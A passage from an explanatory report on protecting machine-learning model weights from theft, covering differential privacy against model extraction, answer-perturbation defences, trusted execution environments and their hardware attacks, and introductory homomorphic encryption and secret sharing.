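| CelebA | 5.1 | 70.6%, 65.4% | 80.3%, 90.3% |
| FMNIST | 8.4 | 90.3%, 83.0% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| UTKFace | 9.6 | 81.8%, 69.8% | 90.7%, 84.5% |
| STL10 | 8.8 | 51.6%, 34.7% | 66.3%, 50.1% |

Agreement rose by ten points on CelebA, barely changed on FMNIST, and fell on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD defends effectively against membership inference but not against the other attacks they tried.

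The two cases where agreement fell also had the largest losses of accuracy. On STL10 the private model was right on only about a third of the pictures, so relying on this protection would ruin a company's product. Even then, the surrogate gave the same answer as the private model on half of the pictures, with ten possible answers to choose from.

A stronger privacy guarantee did not reliably make the models harder to copy either. For three of the four collections, the private model with the smaller ε was slightly easier to copy than the one with the larger ε.

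### Why a private model can be easier to copy

Overfitting probably explains the CelebA result. An overfitted model learns details of its particular training examples as well as the general pattern. All the ordinary models classified their own training pictures perfectly but did worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues found that heavily overfitted models were harder to copy. They reason that a copyist rarely has the training set, so cannot reproduce what the model memorised from it. In their tests on ordinary models, copying tended to work less well where membership inference worked better, with a correlation of −0.82. DP-SGD reduces memorisation, so it can remove quirks that a surrogate would otherwise get wrong.

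The results for a better-informed attacker fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues let this attacker use 70% of the target's own training pictures as queries. Against the ordinary CelebA model, these pictures produced a worse copy than fresh ones did, with 75.4% agreement instead of 80.3%. One reason they suggest is that the model is almost certain about pictures it has seen before, and nearly certain answers give the surrogate less to learn from. The attacker also had fewer of these pictures, which may explain part of the difference. Against the private model, both sets of pictures gave 90.3% agreement. DP-SGD had made the model treat its training pictures much like any others, which protects the people in them but also helped the attacker copy the model.

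### An experiment on sensor recordings

Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They accept that differential privacy alone does not prevent extraction, but conclude that it makes extraction less successful. They trained their target model, a small neural network called LeNet, on FordA, a public collection of sensor recordings in two classes. They used DP-SGD with 11 noise levels, from σ = 0.1 to σ = 2.

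The attacker in this experiment has taken over a device that sends recordings to the model, but it sees only the model's final answers. It queries the model with 15% or 30% of the test recordings, plus an equal number of slightly altered copies, and trains its own LeNet on the answers without adding noise. Trieu and colleagues ran every combination with five random seeds and measured both models' accuracy on the remaining recordings.

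They measure protection by the gap between the two accuracies, and take a larger gap to mean that the model is harder to copy. But in their own results, the gap shrinks as the noise grows. For the attacker with 30% of the recordings, it was:

| Noise (σ) | Target's accuracy minus surrogate's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 points |
| 0.3 | 8.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.2 points |
| 1.0 | 4.9 points |
| 2.0 | 2.4 points |

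At σ = 0.1, ε is in the tens of thousands or higher, so the privacy guarantee has no practical value. By σ = 0.5, ε has fallen below 10. The gap nearly halved over the range in which the guarantee became meaningful, so by Trieu and colleagues' measure, noise made the model easier to copy.

That conclusion would also be wrong, because the accuracy gap between the target and the surrogate is a poor measure when the target itself gets worse. The target's accuracy fell from about 72% at the lowest noise to about 60% at the highest. The surrogate started at about 62%, and the final gap of 2.4 points implies that it ended at about 58%. The surrogate did get worse, but the gap narrowed because it lost only about 4 points while the target lost about 12. If the noise had reduced the target to random guessing, the gap would have been close to zero, but the target would not have been worth stealing.

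The accuracy gap also doesn't measure how often the two models agree. If the target is right on 60 recordings out of 100 and the surrogate on 58, they could agree on as many as 98 recordings or as few as 18. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a surrogate can imitate a target closely even when the target is inaccurate.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of copying. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether surrogates with high agreement really behave like their targets, since earlier research found that models with similar accuracy can differ in fairness.

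A better experiment would report both models' accuracy and their agreement. It would also include a target that is equally inaccurate for another reason, such as having less training data. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Trieu and colleagues made that comparison, so their results cannot show whether differential privacy protects a model any better than lower accuracy alone would.

### Explanations that help a copyist

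Some services give counterfactual explanations with their answers, describing a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. These explanations help customers, but a copyist can also use them to learn roughly where the model's answer changes, which would otherwise take several queries to find.

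*Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024) measures how much counterfactual explanations help an attacker copy a model. In its experiments, a separate neural network generates the explanations, and the attacker sends up to 1,000 random queries without knowing anything about the training data. On a dataset about borrowers, the surrogate reached 80% agreement with the target model after 50 queries with explanations, but needed more than 1,000 without them.

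They then trained the explanation generator with differential privacy. On the same dataset, agreement ranged from about 60% to a little over 80% as the number of queries grew, close to the 57% to 79% the attacker achieved without explanations. On a dataset of house prices, the attacker did worse with the private explanations than with none, reaching at most 68% agreement instead of 75%.

In these tests, differential privacy removed most of the extra help explanations gave the attacker, but the attacker could still learn from the model's answers. A company could get roughly the same protection by not offering explanations, although transparency rules may require them.

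A July 2025 follow-up by Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested noise in the model, in the explanation generator and in both. On house prices with no noise, the surrogate reached 70% agreement with 50 queries and 80% with 1,000. With the most noise in the generator, it reached 50% with 50 queries, no better than guessing between two answers, and 72% with 1,000. The attacker therefore needed about 20 times as many queries to get a surrogate of similar quality. The lightest noise in the model alone reduced the best surrogate's agreement only from 80% to 76%, and noise in both places reduced it to 70%.

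These are the most encouraging results for differential privacy as a defence against copying, but the noise also made the models and their explanations much less useful. On a dataset of brain recordings, the most noise in the model cut its accuracy from 94% to 85% and the share of positive cases it found from 90% to 66%. A pneumonia model with the same loss would miss 34 of every 100 sick patients instead of 10. On house prices, the changes suggested by the explanations raised the model's probability for the desired answer by 0.488 on average without noise in the generator, but by only 0.055 with the most noise.

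### Noise near the decision boundary

A company can also alter the model's answers without changing the model itself. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) propose doing this only near the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get a "yes" from those that get a "no". Many extraction attacks concentrate their queries there. For example, a thief can repeatedly halve a range to find the point where the answer flips. Most ordinary customers' queries are further from the boundary.

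BDPL stands for "boundary differentially private layer". It is software that runs between the model and the customer, and it handles each query as follows:

1. The owner chooses a distance Δ in advance. Any query closer to the boundary than Δ counts as sensitive.
2. To test a query, the software moves each input value up by Δ and then down by Δ, one value at a time, and runs the model on every altered version. If any of the answers changes, the query is sensitive.
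3. If the query is not sensitive, the customer gets the true answer. If it is, the software keeps the true answer with probability *p* and otherwise reverses it.
4. The software stores the noisy answer and returns it again if the identical query comes back.

The probability of keeping the true answer is

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

This is about 84% at ε = 1 and about 54% at ε = 0.01, where the answer is little better than a coin toss.

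Step 3 is a form of randomised response, the survey method in which people toss coins before they answer. It satisfies a condition that Zheng and colleagues call ε-boundary differential privacy. Take any two sensitive queries with true answers y₁ and y₂ and noisy answers A(y₁) and A(y₂). Then

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

An attacker who starts with even odds that the true answers to the two queries are the same cannot become much more confident either way after seeing the noisy answers. It therefore cannot tell whether the boundary runs between the queries.

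The formula for *p* follows from this condition. Two noisy answers match if the true answers match and the software keeps or reverses both, or if the true answers differ and it reverses exactly one. The software keeps or reverses both with probability p² + (1 − p)², and reverses exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the first probability to the second equal to e^ε and solving for *p* gives the formula.

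### A different secret

Boundary differential privacy borrows the mathematics of differential privacy, including ε and the limit of e^ε, but it protects something else.

| | DP-SGD | Boundary differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | Whether one record was in the training data | Whether two borderline queries have the same true answer |
| Where the noise goes | Into the gradients during training | Into the answers to borderline queries |
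| If a thief gets the weights | The guarantee still holds | The thief can compute every true answer |

Neither guarantee implies the other. If the diagnostic company trains with DP-SGD and gives exact answers, anyone can search for the model's decision boundary. If it trains without noise and uses BDPL, its patients have no privacy guarantee, because most queries still get true answers from a model that may have memorised their scans. An ε of 0.01 would be a very strong guarantee for patients' records, but in BDPL it means only that the service answers borderline queries almost at random.

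Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms and on census records, using a linear model and a small neural network for each. They scaled every input to the range −1 to 1 and set Δ to 1/8 and ε to 0.01. The surrogate's agreement on sensitive queries fell by up to 12 points. In three of the four cases, more than 80% of all answers remained correct. The width of the zone mattered more than ε; reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered agreement by at most 4 points.

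The method would suit a diagnostic service badly. It would give the least reliable answers on borderline scans, where a clinic most needs help. The test in step 2 also requires two extra runs of the model for every input value, which means 226 runs for a mushroom record with 113 values and more than 100,000 for a scan of 224 by 224 pixels. And BDPL works only for models with two possible answers.

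### Averaging the noise away

If a service adds noise to its answers, an attacker can ask the same question several times. The errors tend to cancel out if the service draws the noise independently from the same distribution each time. At ε = 1, for example, the majority of five separate BDPL answers is correct about 97% of the time. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) describe an attack based on this idea in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*.

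The query-flooding attack begins by sending each query twice and estimating how uncertain the average answer is. It keeps doubling the number of repeats until the uncertainty falls below a limit the attacker has chosen. For a linear model with *n* weights and an offset, the attacker needs good estimates for *n* + 1 different queries, and can then solve for the weights and offset as if there had been no noise. For other models, the attacker trains a surrogate.

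BDPL stores its answers so that an attacker can't get fresh noise by repeating a query exactly, but the attacker can change each query by a tiny amount. The software then treats it as new and draws fresh noise, while the true answer almost always stays the same. The formal guarantee covers only two answers at a time, so it does not rule out this attack, and a thousand noisy answers to nearly the same question reveal far more than two do. DP-SGD's accounting program adds up the privacy loss from every training step, but the definition of boundary differential privacy includes no such total across queries.

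Yan and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, again with linear models and small neural networks. The copies agreed with BDPL-protected models on more than 80% of test records, close to the result without protection. However, Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, where BDPL reverses about 16% of sensitive answers. At 0.01, the setting Zheng and colleagues preferred, it reverses about 46%, and an attacker would need roughly 700 answers instead of five for the same 97% confidence. The attack would be slower and easier to notice, but still possible.

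Yan and colleagues also propose a defence that increases the noise as the attack proceeds. A monitoring program estimates how much information about the training data the queries and answers have revealed, and the service lowers ε as the total approaches a limit. Against heavy query flooding, this kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. But a busy clinic could also get worse diagnoses as it sent more scans, because the program doesn't measure why a customer sends queries. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence only slows the attack and works less well for models with many inputs.

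### Which noise misleads a copyist

*Model Privacy*, the framework by Wang and colleagues, helps explain these results. It treats model stealing as a different problem from the attacks on datasets that differential privacy addresses. It compares defences fairly by requiring each one to worsen honest customers' answers by the same amount, then measuring how far the attacker's copy is from the original.

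Adding independent noise to a model's scores harms honest customers more than attackers, who can average much of it out. Suppose the company adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. A clinic that sends one scan gets the full error, while an attacker who averages 100 noisy scores has a typical error of only 0.1. If an attacker fits a linear model to *n* answers, the model's squared error is typically on the order of 1/*n* times the squared error in the answers customers receive.

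An error that is the same in every answer does not average out. If the company adds 1 to every score, the copy's scores will also be 1 too high, no matter how many queries the attacker sends. Wang and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best defence against one common method, *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts an answer by averaging the answers to the most similar queries. But an attacker who knows the correct scores for a few scans could estimate the shift and subtract it.

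Noise can work better still if the company designs it for the attacker's method. The framework's Order Disguise defence targets an attacker who fits a polynomial curve. It adds errors that follow a more complicated polynomial, so the attacker's program fits them as if they were part of the model. In a simulation with a simple quadratic function, an attacker copied the undefended model exactly from 20 queries, and independent noise protected it only a little. Order Disguise was the only defence tested that gave the attacker a larger error than it gave customers.

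Wang and colleagues also tried to protect a model that detects hate speech. Its owner had trained it on about 160,000 labelled comments, which would cost more than $1,000 to label at one cent each. With no defence, an attacker paying one cent per query could build a copy with 90% of the original's performance for about $10. Randomly shuffling some of the answers made little difference.

A defence called Misleading Shift did much better. It finds the class that the model has predicted most often and pushes every answer towards that class. The surrogate learns to predict that class nearly every time, and in the experiment it became almost useless for detecting hate speech.

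Misleading Shift works because its errors all point in the same direction, unlike the noise that DP-SGD or BDPL adds, and it provides no privacy guarantee for the training data. It could also be dangerous in medicine. If most of the scans a clinic sends are healthy, the defence would push the results for its sick patients towards "healthy" as well.

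## Secure hardware

Misleading answers can spoil a rival's copy of a model, but they don't stop someone who can read the weights. Encryption protects the stored file, but the weights are still readable in memory whenever the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect them there. The hardware isolates an area of the machine from everything else, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read its memory. Companies that sell the technology call it confidential computing.

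### Releasing the key to approved code

Suppose the diagnostic company wants to run its model on a rented cloud server without trusting the cloud firm. It could do so in six steps:

1. The company encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file. It keeps the key on a machine of its own.
2. The cloud server starts the company's program inside a TEE. As the program loads, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
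3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is attestation.
4. The company's own machine checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.
5. If they match, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries.

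If an engineer at the cloud firm adds a command that prints the weights, the measurement changes and the company withholds the key. Copying the server's memory while the program is running doesn't help the engineer either, because the processor encrypts whatever the TEE writes there.

### Whom the company still has to trust

The company no longer has to trust the cloud firm's administrators, its operating system or the other customers on the server. It still has to trust that nobody tampers with the hardware, and it has to trust the chip manufacturer, which vouches for the signing keys and writes the chip's internal software. On a server with graphics processors (GPUs), that can mean trusting both Intel and NVIDIA.

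The company's own program is another risk. Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe, so a program with a bug that lets customers download the weights would still produce a valid report. More code inside the TEE makes such a bug more likely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares two Intel designs on this point. SGX can protect a single program and a small amount of supporting software. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. TDX is much easier to use for complex AI software, but the company must also trust that operating system.

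The connection that carries the key can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used protocol for connecting to a TEE. An attacker could let a customer verify a genuine TEE and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A company could therefore do every check correctly and still send its key to a thief.

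### The cost in speed

A TEE slows a model down mainly because the hardware encrypts data as it moves. Chrapek and colleagues, who received some funding and hardware from Intel, ran Llama 2 language models on Intel processors. On a single processor, the TEEs reduced the text produced per second by roughly 5% to 11%. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead of TDX to between 12% and 24%, and that of SGX to as much as 230%, partly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

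They also measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with a confidential mode. The loss is this small partly because the H100 does not encrypt its main memory or protect the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Two studies give quite different figures for how much confidential computing slows a GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on an H100 rented from Google. In confidential mode, the server produced 15.0% less text per second with the smaller model and 17.5% less with the larger one, and users waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of only 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but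 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.

They attribute this range to confidential mode slowing communication but barely slowing arithmetic on the GPU. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for every step of text generation, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program sent the commands together, each step took only 4% longer. Training on eight GPUs was harder to speed up, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with one another.

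| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, answering queries | About 5% to 11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, answering queries | 4% to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100, answering queries | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s with tuned software, answering queries | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s with standard software, answering queries | 30% to 40% |
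| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

Attestation itself adds little delay while the model runs. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that handles attestation for a language model on a confidential GPU. The protected virtual machine was no slower with this system than without it.

The diagnostic company may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that for small workloads, confidential GPUs could cost up to twice as much per word of output as a CPU with a TEE. A 100 MB image classifier might run well enough on the CPU.

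### Protecting weights and protecting users

Companies can already rent this hardware. Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered confidential H100s. NVIDIA (2025) also listed a confidential mode for single Blackwell GPUs in its release notes from that August. A model owner can use such a server to keep its weights from the cloud firm, but the firm can still get them if the owner uploads them unencrypted or releases the key without checking the attestation.

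Apple uses secure hardware to protect users' data rather than model weights. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone. Apple owns both the servers and the models, so it doesn't need to hide the weights from the operator, but it wants to assure users that even its own staff cannot read their requests. The user's phone therefore checks the server before sending anything, much as the diagnostic company checks a machine before releasing its weights. The phone verifies that the server is running software that Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect, and it encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it.

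Messaging companies make a similar promise to users. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that some AI features need more computing power than a phone has. They question the solution technology companies offer, which is to use TEEs on their servers. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is one such system, and SC Media lists it among those that the diversion attack affects.

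A single TEE can protect both the customer's prompts and the owner's weights. Asad and Grunseid point out that a cloud operator could otherwise read both. But a company that says only "our AI runs in a TEE" has not specified which of the two it is protecting, or from whom.

### Training inside a TEE

The same method could let the hospitals train a model that they cannot read. In each round, the company would send the encrypted weights to a TEE at every hospital and release the key after attestation. The program inside would decrypt the weights, train them on the hospital's scans and encrypt the update before it left the TEE. The update must be encrypted because it can itself be a complete set of weights. The company would still send its model out 2,000 times, but each hospital would hold only encrypted files that it could not read.

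This creates a new problem for the hospitals, which would be running a program that reads their patients' scans and sends out messages they cannot inspect. Attestation can help here too. If the company shows them its source code, the hospitals can check that the code sends only clipped, noisy updates, and then use the measurement to confirm that the TEE is running that code.

Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier examples. Citadel trains the model and combines updates inside SGX. PPFL, designed for mobile devices, trains the model one layer at a time inside the TEE, which makes training much slower.

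Memory is the main obstacle on small devices. Many phones have TrustZone, the TEE for ARM processors, but Ait Messaoud and colleagues say that a program can typically use only 3 to 5 MB of its protected memory. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives a limit of up to 30 MB in some cases, and notes that leading models of the type studied often take up more than 500 MB. Even the company's 100 MB classifier would not fit. A hospital can buy a server with a much larger TEE, but on phones, designers have mostly tried to shield only part of the model.

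### GradSec and Pelta

Ait Messaoud and colleagues built GradSec to protect training data. It trains selected layers inside TrustZone and the rest in ordinary memory. Someone who controls a client's device could use the gradients to reconstruct images or infer who was in the training set, and hiding the right layers makes this harder. The server accepts only clients with a TEE and can use attestation to check their code.

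They measured the cost on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a five-layer image classifier. The sizes of the layers also show how much of the model each setting would hide from a thief:

| Layers inside the TEE | Share of weights hidden | Training time per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Layer 2 | 4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Layer 5 | 87% | 6.9 seconds |
| Layers 2 and 5 | 91% | 7.4 seconds |
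| Layers 2 to 5 | 99% | 8.1 seconds |

Hiding layer 2 is enough to stop the image reconstruction attack and adds 20% to training time. That suits GradSec's purpose, but it leaves 96% of the weights in ordinary memory. Hiding layer 5 as well raises the added time to 235%, mostly because the device is slow to set aside protected memory for such a large layer.

GradSec also has a mode that shields different layers in different rounds. This mode worked best against an attack that infers sensitive properties of other participants' data, such as gender. The attack's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. But the mode is a poor choice for protecting the weights. In the recommended setting, two neighbouring layers are inside the TEE at any time, and every layer is outside it in at least 30% of rounds. A client could save each layer whenever it appeared in ordinary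 memory and assemble a nearly complete model from the last few rounds.

Queyrut and colleagues built their system, Pelta, for a different scenario, in which a client copies the shared model from its own device's memory and uses it to design stickers that make self-driving cars misread road signs. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how to alter an image by working backwards through the network from the answer to the pixels. Pelta hides the first few steps of the network in a TEE, so the calculation cannot reach the pixels.

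Queyrut and colleagues tested the shield on 1,000 images that a large image classifier had labelled correctly, altering them with a standard attack. The model labelled 99.2% of the altered images correctly with the shield and 1.2% without it. The shield hid only 1.34% of the model and needed about 15 MB. But the researchers simulated the TEE by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, and the attacker made only a crude attempt to replace them. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a better substitute, though this gets harder as the hidden part grows.

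### Why hiding some layers is not enough

If a TEE hides only 1.34% of a model, a thief has little left to reconstruct. *TBNet* (2024) explains how an attacker can reconstruct the missing part. When some layers run inside the TEE and the rest outside, data has to pass between them. The attacker records what goes into the protected layers and what comes out, then trains substitute layers to do the same job.

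This is the same problem as copying a whole model through its answers, but easier, because the attacker sees numbers inside the network instead of a final diagnosis. Suppose a hidden layer only computes weighted sums of 768 numbers, and the attacker can see both the numbers and the sums. After 768 suitable inputs, the attacker can solve for every weight exactly, however many sums the layer computes. Most real layers are more complicated, so the attacker has to train a substitute instead.

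Hiding most of the weights doesn't solve this either. GradSec's fifth layer holds 87% of its model's weights, but it turns features found by the earlier layers into a final answer. As with the noisy layer in SentinelFL, a hospital with its own labelled scans could keep the readable layers and retrain only the missing one. If the company had started from a public model, the hospital might also be able to replace the hidden layers with that model's.

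Other designs disguise the weights before they leave the TEE. ShadowNet transforms them, runs the heavy arithmetic on a faster, unprotected chip, and restores the correct results inside the TEE. *TBNet* describes this as more secure than hiding a few layers, but notes that it still reveals the architecture, which may be valuable in itself.

A company that mainly wants to keep its weights secret should therefore prefer to run the whole model inside the TEE if it fits. Shielding only part of the model can help protect training data or make adversarial images harder to design, but success at either does not show that the model is hard to steal.

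### Attacks on the hardware

Even full shielding depends on the TEE working as the manufacturer intends. Since 2025, several research groups have broken TEEs by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. Intel says two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose material SGX protects, including the keys that sign attestations.

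TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025, extended this to newer servers. In their summary of the work, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that a program is running in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on a GPU with no TEE protection. They found AMD's newest server TEE vulnerable to the interposer as well.

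Attacks of this kind are particularly dangerous for key release. The diagnostic company would receive a valid signature and the right measurement, and would then send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. The thief would not have to break into the TEE that was supposed to hold the weights, because an attestation key stolen from one machine can be used to sign a false attestation for another.

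*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger design to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large AI models need that space.

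DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor carries on with old data that still decrypts correctly. The attacker doesn't need to recognise any values. According to De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, the parts cost $159, and an attacker who controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install them. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read the memory of a protected virtual machine and, separately, forged an attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they read the memory only in TDX's default mode. The forgery also works in the stricter mode that Intel offers.

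Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that reads and changes protected memory on AMD servers, or forges attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another, which extracts a secret that one generation of AMD's server processors uses to derive its attestation keys. Both matter to a company that rents servers, because the cloud firm controls the software around the TEE.

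### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's reply to the researchers, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to SecurityWeek, both companies had responded similarly to the earlier Battering RAM attack, and Intel had urged customers to protect their machines physically. The researchers who found Battering RAM said that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

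This position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where few people can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* also considers such locations more resistant. But De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that even there, a technician could install an interposer, someone could tamper with the server before delivery, or the authorities could demand access.

### When the hospital owns the machine

In federated learning, the company may be trying to protect its weights from the organisation that owns the hardware. A hospital can open its own server whenever it likes and controls the software around the TEE, so it already has all the access that DDRop requires. Manufacturers design server TEEs on the assumption that the operator provides physical security, but many customers use them because they do not trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point out the same mismatch in other applications.

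A TEE is still useful here because it stops hospital employees with access to the training server from simply copying the weights. A thief would need specialist skills and equipment, and could hardly claim to have kept the weights by accident. That might be enough to deter twenty hospitals that have signed contracts and have no plans to sell a diagnostic product. It is much less reassuring if one participant is a competitor with a good hardware team, because that team only has to succeed once to steal the model.

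Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to processors in known, secure locations. The company could apply this by moving each hospital's training to a TEE in an independent data centre, where neither the company nor the hospital could open the machine. But the hospitals would then have to send their scans there, and their rules might not allow that even if the scans were encrypted.

### Answers from a shielded model

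Even if nobody outside the TEE can read the weights, a rival can still train a surrogate on the diagnoses that the service has to return. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks. They are discussing adversarial images, but Pelta does not prevent black-box extraction either.

During training, the company can largely avoid this problem. The hospitals do not need diagnoses from an unfinished model, so the program inside the TEE can return only the encrypted update.

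Selling the finished model is harder, especially if a hospital chain insists on running it on its own servers. A TEE could keep the weights from the chain's staff, but the company would no longer see the queries, so someone at the chain could run hundreds of thousands of scans through the model overnight without the company noticing. The company would have to build a limit into the approved program, such as a maximum number of scans a day. It would also have to store the running count somewhere safe, since an attack like DDRop, which makes a processor read old data, might reset the count to an earlier value.

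## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared weights

A TEE has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so they are only as safe as the chip. Cryptography can remove that step. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute together on numbers that none of them can see in full.

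Neither method requires trusting a chip manufacturer. But both are much slower than a TEE, and systems that use them often protect something other than the weights. If a supplier tells the diagnostic company that its AI "runs on encrypted data", the company should ask which data the system encrypts and who holds the key.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

In this toy version of HE, all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,026 becomes 26 and −396 becomes 604. The company's secret key is 123. To encrypt a single digit *m*, it picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and computes

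b = 123a + 100m + e

The encrypted digit is the pair (a, b). For a weight of 3, with a = 457 and e = 2, the first term is 56,211, which becomes 211. So b = 211 + 300 + 2 = 513.

A server without the key can double this weight by doubling both numbers, which gives (914, 26). To decrypt the result, the company computes 123 × 914, which becomes 422, and subtracts it from 26. That leaves −396, which becomes 604. The nearest multiple of 100 is 600, so the answer is 6. The server has doubled the weight without learning that it was 3. It can also add two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs, and weighted sums make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

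The leftover 4 is twice the original error. The error grows with every operation, and once it reaches 50, the company reads the wrong digit. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows unlimited calculation by repeatedly refreshing the encrypted numbers to shrink the error, but this takes a lot of computing time.

The errors also make the scheme secure. Without them, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key with ordinary algebra. Anyone could break the toy version by trying all 1,000 keys, but real keys are far too long for that. Cryptographers call the task of recovering a long key from many slightly wrong equations "learning with errors" (LWE).

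### Encrypted scans and encrypted weights

The usual arrangement keeps the user's input secret but not the model. For example, a clinic encrypts a scan with its own key, a company's server runs the model on the encrypted scan, and the clinic decrypts the diagnosis. Trieu and colleagues tested FHE this way with a software library called Concrete-ML, which they point out "does not encrypt or secure the model itself". This protects the patients' data from the company, but an intruder on the company's server can still copy the weights.

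Trieu and colleagues note that some FHE systems can encrypt the weights as well. That would help if a hospital chain insisted on running the model on its own servers. The company would encrypt the weights with its own key and send them to the chain. The chain's server would run the model on unencrypted scans and produce a diagnosis encrypted with the company's key. The company would have to stay online to decrypt every diagnosis, and it would learn the results. It could not give the chain the key, because the same key decrypts the weights.

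Even this service could leak the model. The chain could send back an encrypted weight instead of a diagnosis, and a company that decrypted whatever it received would reveal its weights one at a time. If the company returned only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the leak would slow to one bit per query. The company could also demand a cryptographic proof that the chain had run the agreed calculation, though this would require more computation.

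### Splitting a weight between two parties

MPC often relies on secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking shares. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 256, so it starts again from 0 after 255. The company can split the weight 37 into the shares 200 and 93, which add up to 293, or 37 modulo 256. Someone who sees only the 200 learns nothing about the weight, because it could be any number from 0 to 255, depending on the second share.

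Now two parties want to multiply the weight by 3, a number they both know. Each multiplies its own share:

- 200 × 3 = 600, which becomes 88.
- 93 × 3 = 279, which becomes 23.

The results add up to 111, which is 37 × 3. The parties did not need to communicate until they combined their answers.

If the 3 is also secret, perhaps because it comes from a patient's scan, the parties have to share that too, for example as 250 and 9. The product is then

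(200 + 93) × (250 + 9)

The first party can compute 200 × 250 and the second can compute 93 × 9. But 200 × 9 and 93 × 250 each need one share from each party, and neither party can reveal its shares.

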